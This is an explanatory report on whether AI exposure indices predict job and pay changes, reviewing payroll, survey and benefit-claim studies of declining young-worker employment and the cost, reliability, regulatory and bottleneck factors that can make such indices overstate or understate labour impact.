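Slow adoption is less likely to explain a failed prediction about AI than one about industrial robots. Firms had to buy and install robots, and they needed years to reorganise factories around them. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by July 2025 a tenth of the world's population had adopted it, as Broady and colleagues note. If workers in a highly exposed job still hardly use AI several years after they could easily have started, that is stronger evidence against the index than a similar delay would have been against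 a forecast about robots. Employment may still change slowly, because workers can start using a tool long before their employer changes the number of jobs.

Past trends may also be a weaker alternative to today's indices for predicting job growth than they were to Frey and Osborne's. The jobs Frey and Osborne considered risky were often routine ones already in decline, and their probabilities had a correlation of −0.31 with the official growth projections. The 2023 AI scores tend to be higher for better-paid work, and Anthropic found no correlation between them and the official projections for 2024 to 2034. If jobs with high 2023 scores grow more slowly than the rest over the coming years, the official projections will not have predicted it.

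## From adoption to employment and wages

Payroll records, household surveys and benefit claims now cover more than three years since ChatGPT's release, enough for a first look at whether employment has grown more slowly in occupations with high 2023 exposure scores. Like Blinder's index, an AI exposure index could correctly predict where AI is used but still be wrong about job losses, because AI can make a worker either more useful to an employer or less necessary.

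### How equal exposure can go with growth or decline

Economists usually use the task model to analyze how adoption affects employment and wages. In this model, a new technology takes over some of a job's tasks. Workers then need less time to produce each unit of output, so employment falls if output stays the same. But output also becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more of it, and the extra sales create work in the tasks that people still do. As Dominski and colleagues point out, the net effect on an occupation's employment is therefore ambiguous.

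A simplified version shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose AI saves a share s of the labour behind each unit of output, and the price falls in proportion. Demand has a constant elasticity ε, a number that measures how strongly sales respond to price. Then

employment after ÷ employment before = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

Employment falls when ε is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. In the invented example below, every worker in both occupations uses AI and saves the same amount of time with it.

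| | Invoicing | Web design |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved per unit (s) | 30% | 30% |
| Elasticity of demand (ε) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in output | +20% | +71% |
| Change in employment | −16% | +20% |

Businesses send only about as many invoices as they have sales, so cheaper invoicing creates little extra work, while cheaper websites may attract small firms that had none. An exposure index would give the two occupations the same score and correctly predict adoption in both, but the score doesn't measure ε, the responsiveness of demand to price.

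Two jobs with the same average exposure can also differ in how that exposure is spread over their tasks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023 and found that higher average exposure lowers a firm's demand for an occupation. Demand falls less when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. If AI does three of a clerk's ten tasks, the clerk can spend the time saved on the other seven. If it does 30 per cent of every task, the average exposure is the same, but the clerk has no unaffected tasks to move to.

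### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of a labour impact comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using GPT-4's beta scores, which date from 2023 and so could not have been fitted to later employment.

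Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. About half of the 19 per cent gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. The rest came from reduced hiring, as young workers left the most exposed jobs no more often than before but firms took on fewer new ones.

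Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among 22- to 25-year-olds had little effect on total employment because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment grew by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent overall.

The kind of AI use seems to matter more for young workers' employment than the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's split between automated and assisted use of Claude. For each extra standard deviation of automated use, an occupation's employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Assisted use and overall use had no clear link with employment growth when all three measures were in the same equation. Most exposure scores do not separate automated from assisted use, so they miss the distinction that best predicted slower growth in this study.

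Dominski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They compared each occupation's employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, adjusting for its workers' age, education, sex, race and region. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for each standard deviation rise in an occupation's exposure. One standard deviation is 12 points on their scale, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computing job.

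Total employment fell by 1.9 per cent per standard deviation, with a standard error of 1.5, so the estimate is not distinguishable from zero. It is also almost exactly the loss expected from the young workers alone, who hold about a quarter of these jobs. "No overall loss" therefore means the survey could not detect one, and a small loss would fit the data equally well.

When Dominski and colleagues replaced their own index with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 scores, the estimated decline in young employment was about 10 per cent per standard deviation of exposure. With Felten and colleagues' language-modelling index, it was about 9 per cent. Both sets of scores were fixed beforehand and ranked occupations by how much young employment later fell, so hindsight in the ratings does not explain the result.

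Office and administrative jobs account for 42 per cent of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone for about a quarter. Computing occupations, where exposure rose the most, account for only 2 per cent. In Bick and colleagues' survey, programmers use generative AI far more than customer service representatives do, so a perfect forecast of which workers would use AI would have ranked programmers above the group that lost the most young workers. Companies may have installed software that answers customers directly instead of giving their representatives AI to use.

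About two fifths of the estimate comes from jobs such as nursing, where exposure rose little and the number of young workers held up, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young software developers, so the two studies disagree about technical work.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Large firms and exposed jobs are overrepresented among ADP's clients compared with the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points less in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration.

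Dominski and colleagues' national figures support a larger effect, since they imply a gap of about 19 per cent between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations. But that estimate depends on data from the first half of 2026. Comparisons that end in 2025 give a fall of 3 to 5 per cent per standard deviation instead of 8.

### Unemployment and pay

Massenkoff and McCrory chose unemployment as their main outcome because it measures harm most directly, since an unemployed person wants a job and does not have one. They used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30 per cent who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point, so the result rules out a large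 shock but not a small one.

Unemployment is a poor measure of a hiring slowdown, though. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so a graduate who has never been hired does not count as an unemployed programmer. Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs each month. The rate at which they started jobs in the most exposed occupations averaged 14 per cent below its 2022 level, a drop that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. This agrees with the ADP evidence, but young people may also have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to study.

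Dominski and colleagues found that unemployment among college graduates rose by about half a percentage point per standard deviation of exposure. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in the same jobs also grew. The researchers interpret these results as more turnover among graduates, with some losing jobs while firms hired others.

Pay has changed much less than hiring. In the ADP data, base salaries followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs. The records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed work, so pay may have adjusted in ways the data don't show. In Dominski and colleagues' data, average hourly pay in exposed jobs rose by about 2 per cent per standard deviation of exposure, but this was because the remaining workers were older and better educated. Workers with the same characteristics earned no more than before.

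In theory, pay and employment need not fall together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on the expertise that tasks require. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, employers may need fewer people but pay them more, because the remaining work demands more skill. If it takes over the expert parts, wages may fall. Exposure scores count both kinds of task the same way.

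### Whether AI caused the decline

Economists disagree about whether AI is responsible for these changes. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance claims from US states to estimate workers' risk of claiming benefits in each broad occupation group. The risk in the most exposed groups began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and then levelled off. If AI had caused the rise, the risk should have kept growing as more people used it.

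Frank and colleagues think that interest rates explain much of the pattern. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and the gap in risk between more and less exposed jobs narrowed as rates rose. Exposure appears to have a large effect after ChatGPT's release, but the effect is no longer significant when the equation includes interest rates. Other events in 2022 hit the same jobs, including the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology and a US tax change that made software development more expensive.

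Insurance claims provide little information about people whom firms never hired, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had, and the decline began before ChatGPT's release. These classes were under-represented in well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a weak market for new graduates rather than a problem specific to AI.

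Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT, but they dispute that this explains the whole decline. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, returning relative employment to its old level by November 2022. If the end of the boom explained the whole decline, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to come down.

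Their estimate also barely changes when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. The two teams measure different things, so their results are partly compatible. Rising interest rates could have pushed up benefit claims among workers of all ages in 2022, while AI or something else continued to reduce hiring of young workers.

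Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls to 9. They argue that education may be part of how AI affects work, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. If so, the true effect would lie between 9 and 18 points. Dominski and colleagues offer some evidence against a general graduate slump. Among under-30s, the fall was about 10 per cent for those without a degree and about 3 per cent, with a wide margin of error, for those with one.

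They also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to years when the technology could not have had an effect. They compared the period from late 2021 to late 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier and found a change of less than 1 per cent among workers under 30, well within the margin of error. Exposed occupations were therefore not already losing young workers before generative AI. But the test provides little evidence about a downturn that started in 2022 and built up slowly, like the one Frank and colleagues describe.

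### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work could also explain the fall in junior hiring, because it makes new staff harder to supervise and train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Across occupations, AI exposure and suitability for remote work have a rank correlation of 0.77, so the estimated effect of either one will include much of the other's effect if a study leaves the other out.

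When considered separately, AI exposure and remote work each predict a drop of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 for a two-standard-deviation increase in the measure. When Lambert and Schindler put both in one equation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also went on to hire relatively fewer juniors, so the result does not depend only on scores of what people could do from home.

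Both of the other teams tested this explanation on their own data:

| Control for remote work | Estimated effect of exposure |
|---|---|
| **Brynjolfsson and colleagues**, ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth | |
| None | −18 points |
| Lambert and Schindler's measure | −15 points |
| **Dominski and colleagues**, under 30, per standard deviation | |
| None | −8.2 |
| Change in the share of staff working remotely | −7.6 |
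| Initial share working remotely | −5.7 |
| Initial share and change | −4.7 |

Dominski and colleagues report their figures in log points, which are close to percentages at this size. As controls are added, the effect keeps its sign and at least half its size, but the margins of error grow, and the last estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that, among jobs people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, the more exposed ones grew more slowly. When they reran Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and job advertisements, and define a junior partly by the role, while the ADP analysis uses age.

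The effects of remote work and AI may not be fully separable. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate pieces of routine work that a machine could handle. If he is right, controlling for remote work removes part of AI's effect.

A forecaster does not need to know the cause. Granger's test checks only whether the scores improve a prediction, and a score that stands in for remote work can do so as long as remote work keeps reducing junior hiring. But a direct measure of remote work would then predict hiring just as well. In Lambert and Schindler's data, exposure adds little once the equation includes that measure. In the other two studies, exposure adds something, though less than the headline figures suggest.

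### Comparing people who use AI with people who don't

Exposure scores matter less when researchers can follow actual users. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in Denmark by linking surveys of AI use to administrative records. Lambert and Schindler report that Humlum and Vestergaard estimated little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Frank and colleagues, chatbot use in a second wave of Danish data was nearly universal in workplaces that supported it, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings. Pay already differed between users and non-users before ChatGPT.

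Denmark is thus the clearest case of widespread adoption without a visible labour impact. Earnings and hours mostly describe people who already have jobs, so hiring could still have fallen. However, Dominski and colleagues cite three studies of Nordic administrative data that also found little effect on young workers.

Some American evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by their use of Claude and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states with the heaviest use. Another study, which Frank and colleagues discuss, found that junior employment has fallen since 2023 at firms that advertise for generative AI specialists, relative to other firms. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI use, because firms and states that adopt AI early also differ from others in other ways, and a firm may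 cut hiring before it uses any AI because it expects the technology to improve.

### Official projections and exposure categories

Some researchers check their indices against the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. Massenkoff and McCrory found that for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. Eloundou and colleagues' scores show no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory call the link slight but say it provides some validation, because labour market analysts made the projections independently. Yin and Ogut's reweighting nearly halves the link.

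Agreement between two forecasts is weak evidence for either, since both can be wrong, and these two are not fully independent. According to a BLS presentation, agency staff used exposure scores from Felten and colleagues, and later from Eloundou and colleagues, to identify the occupations that generative AI was most likely to affect, then researched those occupations and adjusted the projections. Observed exposure also relies on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

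The Bureau's projections don't track the exposure scores because its staff used the scores only to help choose which jobs to study, and they expected some exposed jobs to shrink and others to grow. In their presentation, they predict losses in several business and administrative occupations and mixed effects in computing.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own exposure categories in August 2026, intending them for career planning. TechInformed reports that the Bureau combined five outside sources, three that estimate what AI could do and two that record use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, and sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high relative exposure. The top category has 206 occupations. The Bureau warns that the categories are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity, adoption or worker replacement. They also do not separate tasks that AI automates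 from tasks it assists with.

In its new projections for 2025 to 2035, the Bureau expects employment to fall by 5 per cent among customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 per cent among web developers, although both occupations are in the very high exposure category. Exposure is not the only cause of the projected declines. Employment of telephone operators is projected to fall by nearly 28 per cent, largely because companies are switching to automated phone systems.

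### Combining scores and measuring who can adapt

In their 2025 paper, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro tested AI exposure scores against US unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. Individual scores did not predict unemployment risk, but a combination of them had substantial predictive power, probably because each score captures a different aspect of AI, such as robotics, image recognition or language. However, a combination can fit past data more easily than a single score, and the records end before chatbots became widely used, so the result does not show that combining today's scores would improve a forecast for the 2020s.

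Another approach adds information about the workers. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 95.9 per cent of the US workforce, on how well their workers could manage a move to another job. Highly exposed occupations tend to score higher. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt.

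At the other end of the scale, 6.1 million people, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, hold jobs that combine high exposure with low capacity to adapt. Most do clerical and administrative work, the broad field that accounts for the largest part of the fall in young people's employment in Dominski and colleagues' data. Capacity to adapt affects how much harm a job loss would do, but not how likely it is. A government that ranked occupations by exposure alone would put many professionals who are well placed to adapt ahead of these clerks.

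## When an index overstates future labour impact

A job can score high on an exposure index and still employ as many people, at much the same pay, ten years later. Sometimes nobody uses the AI because it costs too much, fails too often, breaks a rule or can't access the data. In other cases people use it but the job remains, because someone has to check the results, one task still needs a person, or customers buy more once the product gets cheaper.

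### When AI costs more than the worker

Employers have little reason to automate a task if the machine costs more than the person. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6 per cent of their time, and a camera with a trained vision model could in principle do it. That would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of building and maintaining the system.

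Svanberg and colleagues made this comparison for 414 visual tasks in US businesses. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be, then estimated the cost of building one that accurate. At the prices of the time, automation would have saved firms money on only 23 per cent of the work, measured by pay. Most firms were too small to spread the fixed cost, and even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The share of visual work worth automating would rise to 88 per cent if a single system for each task served the whole economy.

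These estimates are partly out of date because they assume that a firm trains a system on its own data for one task. A firm can now rent a general model and pay for each use, which removes much of the fixed cost. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied spending by businesses on Ramp, the expense platform where Stevens works. Among firms that had relied most on freelance marketplaces such as Upwork before ChatGPT, each $1 less spent on freelancers by late 2025 was associated with only $0.03 more spent on AI models. In the next most reliant group, the figure was $0.30.

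Neither figure is the price of having AI do the same work, because Stevens counted only spending on OpenAI and Anthropic and couldn't see what firms paid engineers to set up and run the AI. The firms that relied most on freelancers had also spent unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so part of the later fall in that spending may be a return to normal. Still, even $0.30 is far below $1, so cost is probably no longer much of an obstacle to using AI for freelance writing or coding.

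In Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), Nvidia vice-president Bryan Catanzaro said that computing costs his team far more than its employees do, and Uber's technology chief had reportedly used up the full 2026 AI budget by April. But a large AI bill doesn't mean that AI costs more than a person for the same task. Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so much of its computing is probably for work that no employee could do by hand.

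Full automation can also be too expensive when a task requires high accuracy. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled visual tasks that firms can automate in part. They estimate that a small system that only has to answer yes or no can save 80 per cent of the labour, while one that has to sort images into 500 categories, such as species, saves 35 per cent. Each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, so firms often do best to automate part of the task and leave the rest to people.

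Li and colleagues estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 per cent of the pay for exposed visual work. The earlier estimate was 23 per cent, but the two models count automation differently, so the lower figure does not mean that AI has become more expensive. Li and colleagues expect partial automation to last, including with language models. That is less certain when many firms share one system, because its developer pays for the extra accuracy only once. In their own results, shared systems take over most of any task that firms automate.

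If cost is the obstacle, large firms will use AI for a task while small firms with the same task do not. Svanberg and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 6 per cent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 18 per cent of workers.

### When AI fails or someone has to check it

AI saves less labour than an exposure score implies if it often gets the task wrong. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced effective AI coverage, a measure that accounts for these failures. For each of a job's tasks that appears in Claude's logs, it multiplies the task's share of working time by Claude's success rate, then adds up the results. Suppose a job has two such tasks, one that fills half the day and has a 60 per cent success rate, and another that fills a tenth of the day and has a 90 per cent success rate. Together they take up 60 per cent of the day, but effective coverage is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9,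 or 39 per cent.

Weighting tasks by time and success lowers some jobs' scores and raises others'. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks but not the hands-on laboratory research that takes most of their time, so a plain count of tasks overstates their coverage. Anthropic reports the same for teachers and software developers. A plain count understates coverage for data entry keyers. Only two of their nine tasks appear in the logs, but one is typing in data from documents, which takes up most of their day and which Claude does well.

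On Anthropic's business service, Claude succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 per cent of those that would take five hours or more. Claude judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Its success rates across all work are probably lower, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks they expect it to complete.

But the data come from November 2025, and this obstacle is shrinking. According to the evaluator METR, the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the data, to about five hours for Opus 4.5, released soon afterwards.

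Anthropic also used the success rates to revise its estimate of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth over a decade. The estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 with the success rates from Claude.ai, and to 1.0 with those from the business service.

Checking AI output takes time even when the output is correct. Suppose a report takes an hour to write. AI drafts it in seconds, a person needs 20 minutes to check the draft, and three drafts in ten are so poor that the person has to write the report from scratch. The average time is 20 + 0.3 × 60, or 38 minutes, a saving of 37 per cent. Under the 2023 rubric, a rater would label this task exposed only if they overlooked the checking time.

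An employer could instead test the system and then trust it, but testing takes experts' time too. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives how many expert evaluations are needed to show that a system meets a quality standard. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the system beats the standard. If an organisation tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent, a system with a 4 per cent error rate needs about four times as many evaluations as one with a 3 per cent rate, because its margin is half as large. Automating more of the work doesn't necessarily make approval easier, since the system may be less accurate on the extra cases.

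Where the obstacle is checking AI's work, people who used to do the task now review the output, and in usage logs they work back and forth with AI instead of handing the task over. An index could then predict adoption well and still overstate job losses. This fits the American payroll data, in which automated use of Claude, but not assisted use, was associated with slower employment growth among young workers.

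### When rules or missing connections keep AI out

Most exposure scores don't account for whether people are allowed to use AI for a task. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) uses an index that does. Four language models rated how well AI could perform each work activity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the index combines these ratings with a business risk score from 1 to 5. If the risk is high enough, the activity does not count as automatable, however capable AI is. An index like this would presumably give a low score to authorising drug refills, which the 2023 ratings count as fully exposed.

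A veto of this kind depends on guessing the rules correctly, and they differ between places and can change. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, leaves such rules out, though its developers hope to add restrictions on automating the work of lawyers and judges. The easiest sign to spot that a rule is limiting adoption is a legal requirement for a named person, such as a licensed prescriber, to approve the result. Another is that people use AI for the same work in places where the rule doesn't apply.

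Even when the rules allow AI, it may not have access to the information it needs. A secretary who has to copy text from a records system into a chatbot, then copy the answer back, saves much less time than a rater would estimate by imagining a connected system. Firms may not want to give an outside developer the data needed to adapt a system to their work. Svanberg and colleagues also doubt that a system built for one task will always work for a similar one, since software that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images.

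Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, describe an older case, in which the American telephone company AT&T replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Switching calls interacted with many other tasks in the company, so a machine could not simply take the operators' place. Automatic switching was also profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew.

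If the obstacle is that AI isn't connected to workplace software, people will use AI for a task in chat windows but not through that software. The growth of office tasks on Anthropic's business service in late 2025 may mean that this obstacle is easing in clerical work, where surveys find much less AI use than the exposure scores imply.

### When one task holds up the whole job

An exposure index usually averages a job's tasks, as if each contributed separately to the result. But one bad step can ruin the whole result. A restaurant can't sell a burned meal, however well the cook prepared the ingredients. The economist Michael Kremer described this kind of production in 1993 in his O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to the tasks within a job.

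In their model, the value of a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the steps. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If AI takes over k of the tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Relative to its old level, output becomes

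t^k × [n / (n − k)]^(n − k)

where t is the quality of AI's work as a fraction of the worker's. The first part is what AI's lower quality costs, and the second is the gain from the worker's extra time on the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain the focus mechanism.

Suppose two jobs each have four equally long tasks. In job A, AI can do every task three quarters as well as the worker. In job B, it can do three tasks just as well as the worker and the fourth not at all. An index that averaged these abilities would score both jobs at 75 per cent. The table shows output relative to a worker without AI, assuming AI takes over the tasks it does best.

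| Tasks that AI takes over | Output in job A | Output in job B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0 |

In the model, both jobs produce the most when the worker stays. Handing all four tasks to AI cuts job A's output to about a third, because the flaws multiply (0.75⁴ = 0.32), and job B's to zero. Someone who read the score as the share of the job that AI could replace would instead expect three quarters of the work to disappear from both.

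The two jobs have the same score, but only job A is close to full automation. If AI became as good as the worker at every task in job A, the employer could dismiss the worker without losing output. In job B, AI improvements on the three exposed tasks would never make that possible.

The model exaggerates the gains from focus, because a lawyer who spends eight hours on a negotiation instead of two won't do it four times as well. If extra time adds little, the employer will give each worker more cases instead, and the number of jobs will depend on how many cases there are. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that displacement may be more direct in clerical work.

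AI's effects can also arrive in jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so firms may adopt several tools at once even if AI improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) similarly finds that the gain from automating one step in a sequence depends on whether AI can do the neighbouring steps too, and that much of the gain arrives only when AI is good enough for a longer chain. An exposure score could therefore rise steadily for years with no visible effect, followed by a sudden one.

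Anthropic's productivity estimate of 1.8 points a year shows how much bottlenecks could matter across the economy, because it depends on how easily workers can shift effort between tasks. If shifting is hard (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the estimate falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 if failures also count. If shifting is easy (an elasticity of 1.5), it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Anthropic does not estimate which elasticity is correct.

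Radiology may be a job with a bottleneck. Radiologists have high effective coverage by Anthropic's measure, because Claude does well on their two main tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. Imas counts over 870 radiology AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and argues that instead of replacing radiologists, they help them concentrate on complex cases and patients.

As AI takes over a worker's other tasks, the bottleneck task will take up more of the day, and work will pile up waiting for it. Imas lists seven complementary parts of a management consultant's job, any of which could keep the consultant employed, while a job with only one or two core tasks has little such protection.

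### From a high score to a small change

The obstacles to use compound. In the invented example below, AI could do 60 per cent of a job's tasks. Each later row gives the share of those exposed tasks that meet one more condition, and the last column shows what remains if we multiply the shares.

| Condition | Share of exposed tasks that pass | Share of all tasks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AI could do the task | – | 60% |
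| AI does it reliably | 70% | 42% |
| AI costs less than the worker | 60% | 25% |
| The rules allow it | 80% | 20% |
| Workers or firms take it up | 50% | 10% |

Only 10 per cent of the job's tasks meet all the conditions, although its exposure score is 60 per cent and at least half of the exposed tasks meet each condition. If AI halves the time that 10 per cent takes, and all tasks are equally long, the job needs about 5 per cent less labour.

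Multiplying the shares assumes the conditions are independent, so that AI is no more likely to be cheap or permitted on tasks it does reliably than on other tasks. If the same tasks met every condition, 30 per cent of the job's tasks would remain instead of 10, whereas if different tasks failed each condition, none might remain. The true figure is probably above 10 per cent, because people are more likely to take up AI where it is reliable and cheap. The starting figure is also uncertain, because raters disagree a great deal about the level of exposure.

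The calculation also works only for an index that measures capability alone. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed in a given country only if current technology can do a meaningful part of it with sufficient quality and reliability and at a low enough effective cost. Discounting its scores for reliability and cost would count those obstacles twice.

### When customers buy more

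When AI saves labour, customers may buy more of the cheaper product, restoring some or all of the lost work, depending on how strongly sales respond to price. The earlier example of invoicing and web design assumed that the price falls in proportion to the labour saved, which is reasonable only when pay for the job makes up most of the price. If AI saves 30 per cent of the clerical labour behind a product, but clerks' pay makes up only a tenth of its price, the price falls by 3 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, the same value that led to a 20 per cent rise in web design employment in the earlier example, sales rise by less than 5 per cent and clerical employment falls by 27 per cent.

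Growing demand is therefore more likely to protect people who make most of what the customer pays for, such as freelance designers, than support staff in a large company. The saving also has to reach the customer. A firm with little competition might keep its prices the same and take the saving as profit, so sales wouldn't grow.

Customers may also respond to quality. Gans suggests that a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents could offer a better and cheaper service and attract people who previously went without one. This growth seems most likely where there is unmet demand, such as long waiting lists, and is least likely where customers need a fixed amount, such as one tax return a year.

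### Delay or prevention

Most of these conditions can either postpone the effect on jobs or rule it out, depending on the circumstances:

| Condition | Delays the impact if | Prevents it if |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | prices fall or firms share a system | the task is too rare for anyone to automate at a profit |
| Failure | later models succeed | the task needs information that nobody records |
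| Checking | low error rates let employers check less | a person has to answer for every result |
| Rules | lawmakers or employers relax them | the public insists that a person decide |
| Missing connections | a software company builds them | the owners of the data refuse access |
| An essential task | AI learns to do it | customers want a person to do it |
| Growing demand | sales eventually level off | sales keep pace with productivity |

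An exposure index can still be a leading indicator when the impact is delayed. If clinics take five years to connect their records to AI and then need fewer secretaries, a high score in 2023 was still an early warning. But if something permanently prevents the impact, the high score overstated it.

Automatic switching took a long time to spread through AT&T, but it eventually replaced the telephone operators, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects employment among the few who remain to fall. An index that scored operators as highly exposed when automatic switching was new would have been right that their jobs were at risk, but it could not have predicted when they would lose them.

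A long enough delay in adoption has the same practical effect as preventing it. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if the cost of vision systems fell by 50 per cent a year, firms would find it worthwhile to automate half of exposed visual work by 2026. If the cost fell by 10 per cent a year, automating half would still not be worthwhile by 2042, even though the exposure scores would be the same.

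A forecaster can distinguish delayed adoption from an overestimate by watching what happens when an obstacle is removed. If medical secretaries start using AI soon after their records software includes it, the missing connection had only delayed adoption. If they still don't use it two years later, even though it works well, costs little and is within the rules, either another obstacle is holding them back or the exposure score was too high. Either explanation is a reason to lower the estimate for that job instead of assuming that adoption is late.

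## When an index understates future labour impact

Exposure scores understate AI's effect on jobs mainly because AI improves after the raters have finished. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for a job because nobody there uses AI may be doing so just before AI becomes good at the work. But some low scores would be misleading even if AI stopped improving today.

### What AI learned after the scoring date

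Dominski and colleagues rated the same tasks at four stages of AI and show how quickly exposure scores can become outdated. On their 100-point scale, average exposure across occupations rises from about 12 before generative AI to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. Only 8 per cent of tasks score 50 or more at the chatbot stage, compared with 41 per cent at the agent stage. A list of highly exposed tasks made at the chatbot stage, with 50 as the cut-off, would have left out about four fifths of the tasks that now qualify.

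The kind of exposure also changed. Chatbots and reasoning models mostly reduced the share of work on which people keep an advantage, while agents mostly raised the share that AI can finish without a person. In the American payroll data, slower growth in young workers' employment was associated with automated use of AI rather than other kinds, so the gains from agents may matter more for jobs than their size suggests. These gains are also the least certain part of the index, since the three models' ratings differ most for agents.

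The ranking of occupations held up much better than their exposure levels. Occupations' gains up to the reasoning stage have a 0.98 correlation with their gains up to the agent stage, though partly because the second gain includes the first. The gaps between occupations widened, with computer programmers gaining 65 points over the four stages and roofers fewer than 10. An old score can therefore still rank jobs fairly well after it stops being a usable ceiling.

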